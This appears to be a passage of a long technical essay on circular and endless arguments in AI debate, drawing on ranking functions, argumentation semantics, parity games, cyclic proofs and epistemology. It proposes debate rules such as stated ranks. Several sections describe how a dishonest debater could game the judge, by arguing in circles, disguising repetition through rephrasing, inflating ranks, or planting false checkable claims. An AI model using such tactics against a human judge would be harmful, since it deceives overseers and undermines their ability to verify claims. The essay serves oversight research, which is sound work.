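Computer scientists now call these functions ranking functions. Urban's *Termination Analysis* defines a ranking function as a partial function from program states to a well-ordered set. Its value strictly decreases whenever the program moves from one state to another. Because the function is partial, some states may have no value, and some claims in an argument graph will have none either.

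### Which claims have a rank

In a debate, unlike a program, two players choose the next step, so a ranking has to allow for both the proponent's choice of argument and the opponent's choice of premise. Call the following a ranked defence:

- a set of claims,
- one argument for each claim in the set, with all its premises also in the set, and
- a rank for each claim, higher than the rank of every premise of its argument.

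The ranks can come from any well-ordered set, but for now they are whole numbers. A true checkable claim has an argument without premises, so it can have any rank.

A claim is grounded exactly when it belongs to a ranked defence. To prove this for a finite graph, suppose first that the claim is grounded. Then applying the support operator F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, adds the claim in some round. Let the rank of each grounded claim be the number of rounds before the one that added it, so claims added in the first round have rank 0. A claim added in a later round has an argument whose premises were all already present. The defence uses that argument, whose premises have lower ranks than the claim, so the grounded claims form a ranked defence.

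For the other direction, suppose that a ranked defence contains some ungrounded claims. The ranks are well-ordered, so we can pick an ungrounded claim with the lowest rank. The premises of its chosen argument all have lower ranks, so they are grounded. But F adds every claim that has an argument with only grounded premises, so this claim is grounded too, which is a contradiction.

On the historian's graph, F adds g, then A, then R, which gives

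g = 0, A = 1, R = 2.

R has this rank because of its argument from A. R could also rest on the diary, but it needs only one ranked argument to have a rank. P can't have a rank, because P would have to rank above Q and Q above P, which would put P above itself. Q can't have one for the same reason. S needs P as a premise, so it has no rank either, even though its other premise has one.

Other ranks would also work, such as g = 5, A = 6 and R = 40. The round numbers are the lowest possible. They obey a simple formula, in which ∞ stands for "no rank":

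rank(x) = min over arguments for x of max over premises y of (rank(y) + 1),

where the maximum is 0 for an argument without premises. The minimum is there because the proponent picks the argument, and the maximum because the opponent picks the premise. For R the formula gives min(1 + 1, ∞) = 2, and for S it gives max(1 + 1, ∞) = ∞. A finite lowest rank is also the number of times the opponent can make the proponent move to a new claim if the proponent takes the quickest route. The opponent can lead a debate about R to A and then to g, and no further.

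### When whole numbers run out

Let Eₙ be the claim that 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The judge can check E₀, which is 1 = 1. Each later Eₙ follows from Eₙ₋₁, because adding 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ − 1 gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. So Eₙ has rank n. Now let E be the claim that every Eₙ is true, and suppose the proponent supports E with E₀, E₁, E₂, … as premises. E must have a higher rank than each of its premises, so its rank must be higher than every whole number.

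Yet every debate about E ends, because the opponent has to question some particular Eₙ, and the proponent then needs only n more steps. The proponent can't say how many steps there will be until the opponent has chosen Eₙ.

Ordinals provide the missing ranks. They continue past the whole numbers with ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and eventually ω² and much larger ordinals. Any set of ordinals is well-ordered. E has rank ω, and a claim that rests on E alone has rank ω + 1. Any step down from ω lands on a whole number, which limits how many more steps the debate can take.

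The theorem about ranked defences also holds for infinite graphs if ranks can be ordinals. If F is still adding claims after infinitely many rounds, we collect everything added so far and continue applying F. The rank of a claim is the ordinal that counts the rounds before it appeared. The second half of the proof needs no change, since it only requires the ranks to be well-ordered.

If every argument has finitely many premises, whole-number ranks are enough, even on an infinite graph. One of a grounded claim's premises has the largest rank, and the claim's own rank only needs to be one higher. AI debaters can't list infinitely many premises, but they can make a general claim and invite the opponent to pick an instance. A debate about such a claim may require ordinal ranks.

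Ordinals can also be useful where whole numbers would do. Floyd recommends lists of whole numbers, compared by their first entries, then by their second if the first are equal, and so on. Suppose a historian traces a claim back through three documents in turn. The rank could pair the number of documents left with the number of steps left in the current one. The pair (2, 900) is lower than (3, 1), so the historian may start on a long new document without having said in advance how long it is. For the factorial program, Turing first suggested the ordinal (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, which he thought a pure mathematician would find natural. The version with powers of two works only while the counters stay well below 2⁴⁰.

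### Numbers for attacks and replies

Argumentation theory has a similar tool for attacks. Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, describe min-max numberings, which Caminada had developed earlier with Paul Dunne. The starting point is an admissible labelling, in which every attacker of an "in" argument is "out" and every "out" argument has an attacker that is "in". The numbering covers the arguments that are "in" or "out":

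- If x is "in", its number is 1 plus the largest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers.
- If x is "out", its number is 1 plus the smallest number among its attackers that are "in".

Every admissible labelling has exactly one such numbering, if ∞ is allowed as a number. In the holiday debate, the reply about expedited passports (a) has no attackers, so its number is 1. The objection about the passport (b) has the number 2, and the case for Bali (c) has the number 3. These numbers count the arguments the debaters need to put forward, including the one in dispute. The first rule uses the largest number because the opponent chooses which attack to make, and the second uses the smallest because the defender chooses the reply.

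If two arguments attack each other, and one is labelled "in" and the other "out", each one's number has to be 1 more than the other's. No finite numbers can satisfy this, so both are ∞. A labelling is strongly admissible if none of its numbers is ∞.

Caminada and Harikrishnan give an example that has both kinds of number. A has no attackers, A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks E, and E attacks F. In addition, D has no attackers and attacks E, while G and H attack each other. One admissible labelling accepts A, C, F and G, rejects B, E and H, and leaves D undecided. Its numbers are

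A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, E = 4, F = 5, G = ∞, H = ∞,

so it isn't strongly admissible. A second labelling accepts A, C, D and F, rejects B and E, and leaves G and H undecided. All its numbers are finite. The number of F falls from 5 to 3, because D now answers E directly and nobody needs to go back to A.

Strong admissibility excludes circular defence. A set of arguments is strongly admissible if each member x is defended by a strongly admissible subset that doesn't contain x, so the arguments that defend x don't need x for their own defence. An ordinary admissible set may contain arguments that defend themselves. For example, when two arguments attack each other, each defends itself.

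In a finite framework, an argument can have the number ∞ only because of a cycle. If an "in" argument has the number ∞, so does one of its attackers, since its number is calculated from the largest of theirs. If an "out" argument has the number ∞, so do all its "in" attackers. So we can keep moving from an argument with the number ∞ to an attacker with the same number until we reach some argument twice. *Strong admissibility in acyclic argumentation frameworks* (Caminada, 2020) proves the corresponding theorem, that without cycles every admissible labelling is strongly admissible.

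The largest strongly admissible set is the grounded extension, and it contains all the others. A person can therefore show that an argument belongs to the grounded extension by giving a small strongly admissible set that contains it, with the set's numbers, instead of constructing the whole extension. Caminada and Harikrishnan build such a set by starting from the unattacked arguments and numbering outwards until they reach the argument in question. To reach C in their example, the procedure first accepts A and D, then rejects B, then accepts C. A second procedure removes D, which C doesn't need.

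Checking such an explanation takes polynomial time, but finding one within a fixed factor of the smallest possible size is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it in every case. On benchmark examples, the best of Caminada and Harikrishnan's algorithms gave explanations only marginally larger than the minimum, in about a tenth of the time an exact method took. This is tolerable for a debate as long as the debaters search for the explanations and the judge checks them.

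A debater can also use the numbers to play well. *Winning by Numbers*, a paper on the links between games and argumentation, relates min-max numbers to how long a game lasts when the winner tries to end it quickly and the loser tries to prolong it. Min-max numbers therefore have the same role there as ranks do on the historian's graph.

### Two other kinds of ranking

Researchers also use the word "ranking" for ideas unrelated to whether an argument ends. One is ranking-based semantics, which Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim introduced in 2013. These semantics order arguments from strongest to weakest instead of accepting or rejecting them. For the chain a → b → c, the order is a, then c, then b, because nothing attacks b's attacker, while a defends c. Min-max numbers put b before c because they measure length, not strength. Ranking-based semantics can also compare arguments in a cycle,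 for example by declaring a tie between two that attack each other.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, which dates from the 1980s, assigns each possibility a number for how firmly a person disbelieves it, with 0 for possibilities they don't disbelieve. A historian might give 0 to the diary being genuine and 3 to its being a forgery. That historian believes P quite firmly, although P has no rank in the sense used here. R's rank of 2 in that sense doesn't make it less credible than A.

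### Stating ranks in a debate

Irving and colleagues' original rules don't require debaters to say how far a claim is from something checkable. The rule proposed below would add that requirement. The theorem about ranked defences supports it, but no experiment with trained debaters does.

1. A debater who makes a claim states a whole number as its rank, and the claim keeps that rank throughout the debate.
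2. A debater who defends a claim must support it with premises of lower rank, and the other debater chooses which premise to question.
3. The judge must be able to check any claim of rank 0 directly.

A debater loses the dispute by breaking the second rule, or by relying on a claim of rank 0 that the judge can't confirm. A debater may also ask the judge to check a claim of higher rank, if the judge can.

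The proponent of R gives it rank 2, supports it with A at rank 1 and supports A with g at rank 0. The judge reads the ledger and the debate ends. A proponent of P might start with P at rank 10 and Q at rank 9. When the opponent questions Q, the proponent can support it only with P, whose rank of 10 is too high. No other ranks would work, because ranks that fell at every step around a loop would have to give the first claim a rank lower than its own. So every support cycle has at least one step that breaks the second rule. The opponent can point to that step, and the judge can confirm the violation by comparing two numbers, without understanding anything about diaries.

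A proponent might rephrase P so that the judge takes it for a new claim, and give the new version rank 8. This prolongs the argument, but the ranks still have to fall until they reach 0 at a claim about the diary or the letter that the judge can't check. The rule therefore works even if the judge doesn't recognize a repeated claim. A ban on repetition would fail in that case, and it also wouldn't stop a chain that never repeats. In Demski's argument that 2 + 2 = 5, a debater who gave the first sum rank 100 would reach rank 0 at the claim that 2 + 102 = 105, which the judge could see is false. The honest argument for 4 needs only rank 2, since it ends at 2 + 0 = 2.

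On a finite graph, the proponent can force a win under this rule exactly when the claim is grounded. If it is grounded, the proponent states the lowest ranks and uses the arguments that go with them. If it isn't, the opponent can always question an ungrounded premise, so when the ranks run out, the judge can't confirm the claim in dispute. The same side wins as when endless play counts against the proponent, but here the first rank limits the length of the debate.

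Ranks also fix the step-by-step audit that passed both the list g, A, R and the list of all six claims. If each claim must come with a rank, the first list passes with ranks 0, 1 and 2, but no choice of ranks lets the second pass, because the check fails at P or at Q. Floyd's remark about flowcharts applies here too. Whether a defence ever reaches something checkable depends on the whole graph, but ranks let a judge establish it by looking at one argument at a time. Like Turing's column totals, they are extra information from the author that reduces the checker's work.

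Floyd's method requires checking every command in the program, but a debate follows a single path, so the judge relies on the opponent to lead it to a bad step. If the proponent invented a ranked defence with one bad step among thousands, a judge who tested a few steps at random would probably miss it.

Both debaters should have to state ranks, so that a rival argument like the one in Demski's example needs a rank from the start. The rule also helps when two historians defend opposite claims about the diary with circular arguments. Neither can rank their claims successfully, so the judge can record that neither case reached the evidence instead of ruling against whoever happened to be the proponent.

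### Ranks that are too high, too low or unknown

A dishonest debater could give 2 + 2 = 5 a rank of 10⁹⁰ and obey the rule at every step until time ran out. The rule therefore needs to cap the first rank at no more than the number of steps the debate has time for. As Turing observed, the decreasing quantity can bound the running time, so the judge can compare the stated rank with the available time before hearing any arguments. The cap also excludes true claims whose shortest defence is too long, as depth limits usually do.

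Using ordinals as ranks would again allow debates that must end but take too long. A debater could start at ω, step down to 10⁹⁰ and count down from there. A debate with limited time should allow only whole numbers, or lists of whole numbers with a cap on each entry.

A rank that is too low mostly harms the debater who states it. If the proponent of R gives it rank 1, then A must have rank 0. But the judge can directly check only what the ledger records, not whether the merchant was in Lisbon, so the proponent loses a debate they could have won. The proponent of P gains nothing by stating rank 0, as long as the judge refuses to confirm claims without being able to check them.

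This makes the outcome depend heavily on the judge's checks at rank 0. Suppose the judge wrongly confirms one in ten false claims about handwriting. A debater with a circular case could invent a handwriting claim to support it, give that claim rank 0 and win about one time in ten. If the judge confirmed all such claims, the debater would always win. Ranks show that an argument ends, but they don't make the judge any better at checking the claim it ends on.

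The hardest case for the rule is an honest debater who is right but doesn't know the rank. The debater doesn't need the exact number, because any upper bound works. If R gets rank 15 and A gets rank 14, the debate still ends at the ledger after two steps. Floyd likewise lets the programmer use a well-chosen upper bound instead of the exact number of remaining steps.

Sometimes even a bound is hard to find. One example is a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 27, this gives 82, then 41, and eventually climbs as high as 9,232 before reaching 1 after 111 steps. The claim that 27 reaches 1 has rank 111, because it rests on the claim that 82 does, and so on down to a claim that the judge can check. A debater who has done the calculation can state that rank. A debater who hasn't done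 it for a number with a hundred digits may have good reason to expect that the number reaches 1, but nobody knows a formula that would give a bound. Mathematicians haven't even proved that every starting number reaches 1. There is also no general method for telling which claims have a rank, since Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

A debate could partly allow for this by letting each debater raise a rank a fixed number of times. The debate would still have to end, because the pair (raises left, current rank) falls at every step, even when the debater uses a raise. If the cap is 20 and each debater has two raises, the pair can fall at most 62 times, from (2, 20) to (0, 0). The same claim could then have different ranks before and after a raise, so the judge would have to compare the pairs. A dishonest debater could also use the raises to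 make the debate up to three times as long, but it would still end at a claim that the judge can't confirm.

Ranks also depend on how finely the debaters divide an argument. Suppose the historian gives A rank 1 and g rank 0, and the opponent asks how the judge knows that the ledger refers to this merchant and not to another man of the same name. Answering may take an extra step between A and g, but no whole number is left to rank it. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, addresses a related problem in measuring the depth of published proofs. Park selects one derivation for each statement and defines its depth as the length of the longest chain of prerequisites leading to it. Splitting steps can change that depth, so Park proposes fixing the level of detail before comparing proofs. Debaters can't agree on every detail beforehand, but an honest debater can leave room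 between ranks by giving R rank 20, A rank 10 and g rank 0. Up to nine more claims then fit between A and the ledger.

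## Circular arguments that are sound

If debaters have to state ranks, every support cycle loses. This is reasonable for the diary and the letter, but it also rules out a valid kind of circular argument that engineers use to show that a program is safe. Logicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about when a circular argument establishes its conclusion, covering programs, games on known graphs and formal proofs. Applying them to AI debate means assuming that the judge can tell which of these a claim in ordinary language resembles.

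### A lift that never moves with its doors open

Suppose a program controls a lift, which is always in one of three states:

- O: standing with its doors open. The next state is C.
- C: standing with its doors closed. The next state is O or M.
- M: moving with its doors closed. The next state is C.

In a fourth state, B, the lift would move with its doors open. The proponent claims that a lift starting in O never reaches B. Since O isn't B, this is true if a lift starting in C never reaches B. The claim about C rests on the claims about O and M, and the claim about M rests on the claim about C. The judge can see that none of the three states is B, but the claims about the future rest only on one another. None of them has a rank or belongs to the least fixed point.

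All three claims are true, however. If the lift could get from O to B, it would get there in finitely many steps, and the last step would lead into B from O, C or M. The list shows no such step. Here the greatest fixed point, which contains all three claims, is the right one.

This reasoning is called coinduction. *Coinduction* (2015) gives the rule that the greatest fixed point contains every set of claims that supports each of its own members. The rule does not establish whether those claims are true. The claims about the lift are true because any failure would have to happen after finitely many steps.

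Now suppose the proponent claims that the program eventually stops. It stops from O if it stops from C, from C if it stops from both O and M, and from M if it stops from C. The arrows are the same as before, but all three claims are now false because the program runs forever.

| Claim about O, C and M | Least fixed point | Greatest fixed point | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift never reaches B | none | all three | all three |
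| The program eventually stops | none | all three | none |

An endless run that avoids B satisfies the first claim, while any endless run makes the second claim false. *Coinductive big-step operational semantics* (2008) describes the same choice for inference rules in general. The same set of rules has an inductive interpretation, which is the least fixed point, and a coinductive interpretation, which is the greatest. *Induction, Coinduction, and Fixed Points* (2019) points out that the coinductive interpretation allows an endless chain of reasons but doesn't require one, so a program that stops without reaching a bad state also counts as safe.

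In a debate about the lift, the proponent can state the whole set {O, C, M} instead of going around the circle, and challenge the opponent to name a step that leads out of it, which the judge then checks. A real program has too many states to list, but the proponent can describe the set by a condition, such as "whenever the lift moves, its doors are closed". The opponent looks for a step from a state that meets the condition to one that doesn't. Programmers call a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves an inductive invariant. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) shows that the corresponding coinductive method applies to the safety of any transition system, meaning any set of states with steps between them. Finding a suitable condition can be hard, but in a debate the proponent has to do it.

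The proponent could also keep the rule about ranks and restate the claim as "The lift doesn't reach B within n steps", which has rank n because it rests on the same claim for n − 1 steps. But the opponent could then choose an n too large for the time available, and the proponent would lose even though the lift is safe.

### Parity games

Many claims combine "never" with "eventually". Suppose the lift can also break down (K), after which an engineer repairs it and leaves the doors open. The proponent now claims that the controller can make the doors open again and again, forever, with only finitely many breakdowns. In a parity game, each claim carries a whole number called its priority, and the highest priority that comes up infinitely often decides an endless play. Let even priorities favor the proponent and odd ones the opponent:

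- O has priority 2. The next state is C.
- C has priority 1. The controller chooses O or M.
- M has priority 1. The next state is C or K, and the controller can't choose which.
- K has priority 3. The next state is O.

The proponent chooses between the two reasons for the claim about C because either one is enough, while the opponent chooses for the claim about M because it needs both. The highest priority that occurs infinitely often is 2 exactly when the doors open infinitely often and breakdowns eventually stop.

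The proponent wins from all four states by always choosing O at C. If play starts at M, the opponent can cause one breakdown, but play then continues K, O, C, O, C and so on, without another. The controller avoids further breakdowns by never leaving the floor, which the claim as stated permits. Now suppose the controller has to answer calls, so that C leads only to M. The opponent then wins from all four states by always choosing K, because the loop O, C, M, K repeats forever and 3 outranks 2. In both versions, the least fixed point is empty and the greatest contains all four claims, so a judge who always used the same fixed point would get one of the two cases wrong.

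The two simpler rules for endless play are special cases. If every claim has priority 0, the proponent wins all endless plays, and if every claim has priority 1, the opponent does. The priority rule also covers plays that end if the final position has an arrow to itself and a priority that favors the winner.

Parity games on finite graphs are determined, and Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, also recall the known theorem that the winner needs no memory, only a fixed move for each position. A judge can therefore stop an endless debate as soon as a position repeats, and declare the proponent the winner if the highest priority on the loop is even and the opponent the winner if it is odd. If the proponent is following a winning strategy of fixed moves, that priority must be even, since otherwise the opponent could repeat the loop forever and win.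 The same reasoning applies to an opponent with such a strategy, so the shortened debate has the same winner as the endless one.

Calude and colleagues show that the judge needs much less memory than it would take to remember every position and recognize a repetition. They add to the game a running summary whose size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of positions. If the winner plays from a table, the judge can identify the winner from this summary after finitely many moves.

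### Progress measures

*Small Progress Measures for Solving Parity Games* (Jurdziński, 2000) solves these games with an extension of ranking functions called a progress measure, which gives each position a list of whole numbers. *Solving parity games* (Mukund, 2006) states the conditions for games that the lowest priority decides. When the highest priority decides, the list needs one entry for each odd priority, starting with the largest. A move from a position with priority p meets the condition if the entries for priorities of at least p, compared in dictionary order, fall when p is odd or do not rise when p is even. The proponent needs one such move at each of their positions, while every move available to the opponent must meet the condition.

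For the controller that may stay on its floor, the lists have an entry for priority 3 and an entry for priority 1:

O = (0, 0), C = (0, 1), K = (1, 0), M = (1, 1).

The first entry bounds the number of breakdowns still to come, including the present one, and it never rises. The second entry can rise when the doors open, because a move from O compares only the first entry. The move from C to O lowers the pair from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and both moves from M lower it too. If K came up infinitely often, the first entry would have to fall infinitely often. If breakdowns and door openings both stopped, the whole pair would have to fall at every step after that. Both are impossible because the entries are whole numbers, so the proponent wins.

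When C leads only to M, no such numbers exist, because the pair for C would have to be larger than the pair for M, and the opponent's move back to C would require the pair for M to be larger.

Mukund considers games where only one player still has choices to make, as happens once the proponent has fixed a table of moves. His lemmas show that a progress measure guarantees that every loop favors the proponent, and conversely that if every loop favors the proponent, a progress measure with small entries exists. Proponents in an AI debate could therefore state pairs like these instead of ranks, and the judge could compare them one step at a time. Nobody has tested this with trained debaters.

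### How hard it is to find the winner

Once the proponent's table of moves is fixed, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the opponent has a winning loop. The problem of deciding who wins is therefore in both NP and coNP, which means that "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Finding a winning table is harder. Early algorithms took exponential time, and later ones took about n^√n steps for n positions.

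In 2017 Calude and colleagues brought this down to quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log m + 6) for m priorities. If m grows with n, this bound grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. If m is less than log n, the time is at most proportional to n⁵, so a claim with only a few layers of "never" and "eventually" can be decided fairly quickly on a graph that someone can write out. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (Jurdziński and Lazić, 2017) gives an algorithm based on progress measures that has a similar time bound and needs only slightly more than linear space.

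Whether polynomial time is enough has been an open question since at least 1991. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) claims an algorithm that takes about n²(n + e) steps, where e is the number of moves in the graph. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (Hausmann, Jurdzinski and Piterman, 2026), written nine months later, still gives quasi-polynomial time as the known bound, so the claim is not yet safe to rely on. According to the same paper, all known quasi-polynomial methods use universal trees, which are trees large enough to contain every tree of a given size. Researchers have proved that universal trees can't have polynomial size, so a polynomial algorithm would need a different idea.

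Hausmann and colleagues also extend the method to games that require memory. In a Streett game, for example, the proponent may have to show, for several kinds of complaint at once, that repairs keep happening if complaints keep arriving.

### Proofs that refer back to themselves

Mathematicians sometimes use the claim they are proving inside its own proof. *Sequent calculi for induction and infinite descent* (Brotherston and Simpson, 2010) defines 0 as even, the number after an even number as odd, and the number after an odd number as even. The proof that every whole number n is even or odd starts with n = 0, which is even. Any other n comes just after a smaller number k. By the claim itself, k is even or odd, so n is odd or even.

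This is a cyclic proof, a finite proof with links back to earlier steps. Following the links forever produces an endless argument, but the number under discussion gets smaller each time around. If the claim failed for some number, it would fail for a smaller one, then a still smaller one, without end. That is impossible because whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. Fermat used this reasoning and called it infinite descent.

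Brotherston and Simpson turn it into a test called the global trace condition. On every endless path through the proof, one must be able to follow something defined by induction, such as a whole number, that the proof breaks down into something smaller infinitely often. They show that a proof is sound if it passes this test and uses only the permitted rules.

Demski's argument that 2 + 2 = 5 becomes literally circular if the opponent states it generally, as the claim that 2 + n = n + 3 for every n. The proof leads back to this claim with a larger number each time, so it fails the test. The honest debater's proof that 2 + n = n + 2 passes because it leads back to its own claim with a smaller number. A judge who banned every repeated sentence would reject the honest proof along with the false one.

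The condition is global because checking each loop separately isn't enough. Suppose one loop in a proof lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, while another lowers y by 1 and raises x by 1. Nobody can repeat just one of these loops forever, but alternating between them returns x and y to their original values, so it can continue forever. An opponent must therefore be allowed to combine loops.

A computer can run the test. *Infinitary and Cyclic Proof Systems for Transitive Closure Logic* (2018) describes a method that uses two Büchi automata, which are simple machines that read endless sequences. One accepts every endless path through the proof, and the other accepts the paths that have a suitable trace. The program checks that the second accepts everything the first does. The problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Circular Induction* (2026), although the 2018 paper reports that the check isn't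 prohibitive for proofs found in practice.

Brotherston and Simpson showed that cyclic proofs can replace ordinary proofs by induction, and they conjectured that proofs by induction can also replace cyclic proofs. Stefano Berardi and Makoto Tatsuta disproved the conjecture in 2017 for the systems as stated, but the two kinds of proof are equally strong once both systems include ordinary arithmetic.

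The difference between "never" and "eventually" also applies to programs. Consider a program that subtracts 2 from x until x equals 0. A circular proof can establish that x is 0 if the program stops, without showing that any quantity decreases. But if x starts at 5, it goes through 3, 1, −1 and so on, and the program never stops. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) treats both kinds of claim, and for the stronger one, that the program stops with the right result, it also requires a trace that keeps decreasing.

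### Three theories of justification

Most historical claims, unlike claims about lifts and whole numbers, don't come with rules that settle what supports what, and philosophers have long disagreed about what to do when somebody keeps asking for reasons. In *Infinitism*, Klein lists three possibilities: the reasons stop somewhere, they return to an earlier reason, or they continue forever. The ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus thought none of the three could settle a dispute. When two claims each need the other as proof, he wrote, "we suspend judgement about both". In a debate, this would mean scoring the diary and the letter as a draw.

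Foundationalists hold that chains of reasons end at beliefs that don't need support from other beliefs. In Klein's account, they assume that reasoning can pass warrant (whatever makes a belief good enough to count as knowledge) from one belief to the next but can't create it, so beliefs that support each other only in a circle have no warrant to pass on. Aristotle argued that premises must be better known than the conclusion, and no claim can be better known than itself. Descartes wanted the foundations to be self-evident, but many later foundationalists allow experience to support a foundational belief even though further evidence might overturn it. A judge who accepts only grounded claims applies a foundationalist theory, with the checkable claims as foundations.

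Coherentists deny that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that they needn't defend a speaker who supports C with B, B with A, and A with C. On their view, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by fitting into that system. Laurence BonJour's criteria for a coherent system include consistency, many inferential connections and few unexplained anomalies. A system also does worse by his criteria if it splits into parts with little connection to each other. The diary and the letter support each other but barely connect to anything else, so they do poorly too.

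Critics object that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, and that coherence alone doesn't connect a system to the world. The historian's ten independent pairs of documents raised a similar problem. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Philosophers often call the resulting view weak foundationalism, because in it coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some support of their own.

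Infinitists hold that the chain of reasons for a belief never ends and never repeats. Klein, an infinitist, asks foundationalists whether the feature that makes a belief basic also makes it more likely to be true. If it does, they have given another reason, and the regress continues. If it doesn't, stopping there is arbitrary. He says nobody is a "Wednesday Foundationalist", someone who trusts any belief formed on a Wednesday, because nobody has reason to think such beliefs are more often true. He asks coherentists the same question about membership in a coherent system. He also argues that giving reasons is worthwhile even if more can always follow, because each reason can add warrant.

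An infinitist doesn't have to accept every endless chain. Demski's chain of false sums is endless and never repeats, so having such a chain can't be enough to make a belief true. Infinitism changes the status of the ledger in a debate. The judge may stop there if nobody present doubts it, but an opponent who does can still ask how the judge knows that the page refers to this merchant.

### Two witnesses

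C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to court testimonies that agree, none of which would be enough for a verdict alone. Suppose Ana and Bruno both say the merchant was in Lisbon. Ana saw him at the harbor, and Bruno separately saw him at the customs house. Each report makes the other more believable, so someone might draw support arrows in both directions and object to the cycle.

We can test the objection by erasing the arrows between the witnesses. Ana and Bruno each still have what they saw. Their agreement is corroboration because each has evidence that doesn't depend on the other. But if Ana believes the merchant was in Lisbon only because Bruno said so, and Bruno believes it only because Ana said so, erasing the arrows leaves no evidence for the claim.

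Witnesses can also lack independence without forming a circle. If Ana and Bruno both repeat what the same sailor told them, a judge who hears both learns little more than from hearing one. How much weight to give partly independent witnesses is a question about probabilities.

Lewis and BonJour disagreed about whether agreement can justify testimonies that have no credibility of their own. Lewis thought each testimony needed at least a little credibility, and a simple case supports him. If Ana and Bruno each name a city by rolling dice, they may both say Lisbon, but this is no evidence of where the merchant is. Their agreement is evidence only if the merchant's presence in Lisbon would have made them more likely to say Lisbon.

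The historian might be able to turn the case for the diary into corroboration. The judge can read both documents and confirm that the diary mentions receiving a letter like the one that vouches for it. This match would be a surprising coincidence if different people had forged the two documents without knowing of each other. If the letter spent three centuries in another family's archive, the match supports both documents without assuming that either is genuine. But if the same dealer sold both last year, one forger could easily have produced the match.

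### Choosing the rule for a claim

To decide how an endless exchange should count, the judge needs to know what would make the claim false. "This bridge never carries more than its permitted load" is false if an overload happens at some particular time, so circular support may be enough. "This treatment will eventually work" can be false even though no single day proves it false, so its proponent needs to point to a quantity that decreases as the argument continues. If a claim combines both kinds, the opponent can choose which part to question, or the judge can assign priorities to the parts.

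For a "never" claim, the judge also needs to know that the opponent can raise every way the claim might fail. The proof about the lift depends on the list of next states being complete. If a power cut could open the doors between floors and the list leaves this out, {O, C, M} still passes every check even though the claim is false. A program's code may determine which steps are possible, but for a bridge or a government, the debaters would have to argue about the list first, and that argument might not end in something the judge can check.

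When an argument returns to the same sentence, the judge must determine whether the sentence is still about the same thing. If it is now about a smaller number or an earlier document, the argument may be working down to something the judge can check. If two sources vouch for each other, the judge needs to know how each got its information.

Debaters will try to get the rule that suits them by rewording the claim. The proponent of P might replace "the diary is genuine" with "no test will ever expose the diary as a forgery". The new version is a "never" claim, but a perfect forgery would also satisfy it. The judge has to take the priorities from the meaning of the claim before the debate begins, because either debater could win the endless exchange by choosing them. The proponent would give both P and Q priority 0, and the opponent would give either of them priority 1. The meaning of the lift's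 claims determines their priorities because the claims describe what happens in an endless run. But whether the diary is genuine depends on who wrote it, and an endless exchange about it has no bearing on that.

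## Debate rules meant to make circular arguments lose

The rules of a debate must specify how to score an endless exchange about a claim when the claim's meaning doesn't settle it. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several rules that affect circular arguments, though they designed only some of them for that purpose. None of the proposals includes theorems about support cycles, so the outcomes given here for the diary and the letter are inferences from the rules as written.

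### Pointing to the repetition

On AXRP, Barnes describes two models that each hold a whole tree of questions and answers and follow one path down it until they reach something a human can check. The judge sees the entire path. A commenter in the market-making thread thought this gave debate an advantage over amplification and market making, because a debater can point out that the other's argument is circular.

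In the 100 + 100 example, the third human couldn't see the first human's question. In a debate, the same reasoning would appear in one transcript: 100 + 100 is 150, because 2 × 100 is 150, because 100 + 100 is 150. The other debater only has to point out that the first and last claims are the same.

In the diary example, the proponent states P, supports it with Q and then supports Q with P. The opponent replies that the only evidence for the letter is the diary. The judge can confirm this by rereading the transcript, without knowing anything about the merchant. But the reply shows only that the proponent hasn't supported P. If the opponent claims the diary is a forgery, that claim still has no evidence. The opponent wins only if the judge counts an exposed circle against the debater who relied on it, and Irving and colleagues' instruction to reward the most useful true statement doesn't clearly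 require that. A judge who penalized every circle would also reject sound cyclic proofs.

The opponent can't point to repetition in an infinite regress, because there is none, and a proponent arguing in a circle can disguise the repetition by rephrasing. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*, a 2020 account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, that human debaters did something similar when they could write whatever they liked. The dishonest debater could ignore requests to focus on one part of the argument, and the judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Many debates consisted of both sides repeating slightly different versions of their most compelling points. In such a debate, a debater can easily avoid answering an objection about repetition.

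### Objections, recursion and a depth limit

Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter format. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate. Each round concerns one claim and one objection to it. The debaters simultaneously write short arguments, each with two to four supporting claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which adds it to their own argument, or challenge it. The next round is about one of the challenged objections. This move from an argument to one of its parts is called recursion, and the depth limit caps how often it can happen. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

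Their example is a small version of the debate about counting primes. One debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says eight. In the next round they debate whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and in the last, whether there are two between 5 and 10 or one. The judge can settle this last question, because the only prime between 5 and 10 is 7.

Now suppose the diary is a forgery and the depth limit is 2. In the first round, the proponent supports P with Q. The opponent objects to Q and the proponent challenges the objection, so the second round is about Q. There the proponent supports Q with P, the opponent objects to P, and the third round is about P again. No recursion is left, so the judge must decide whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

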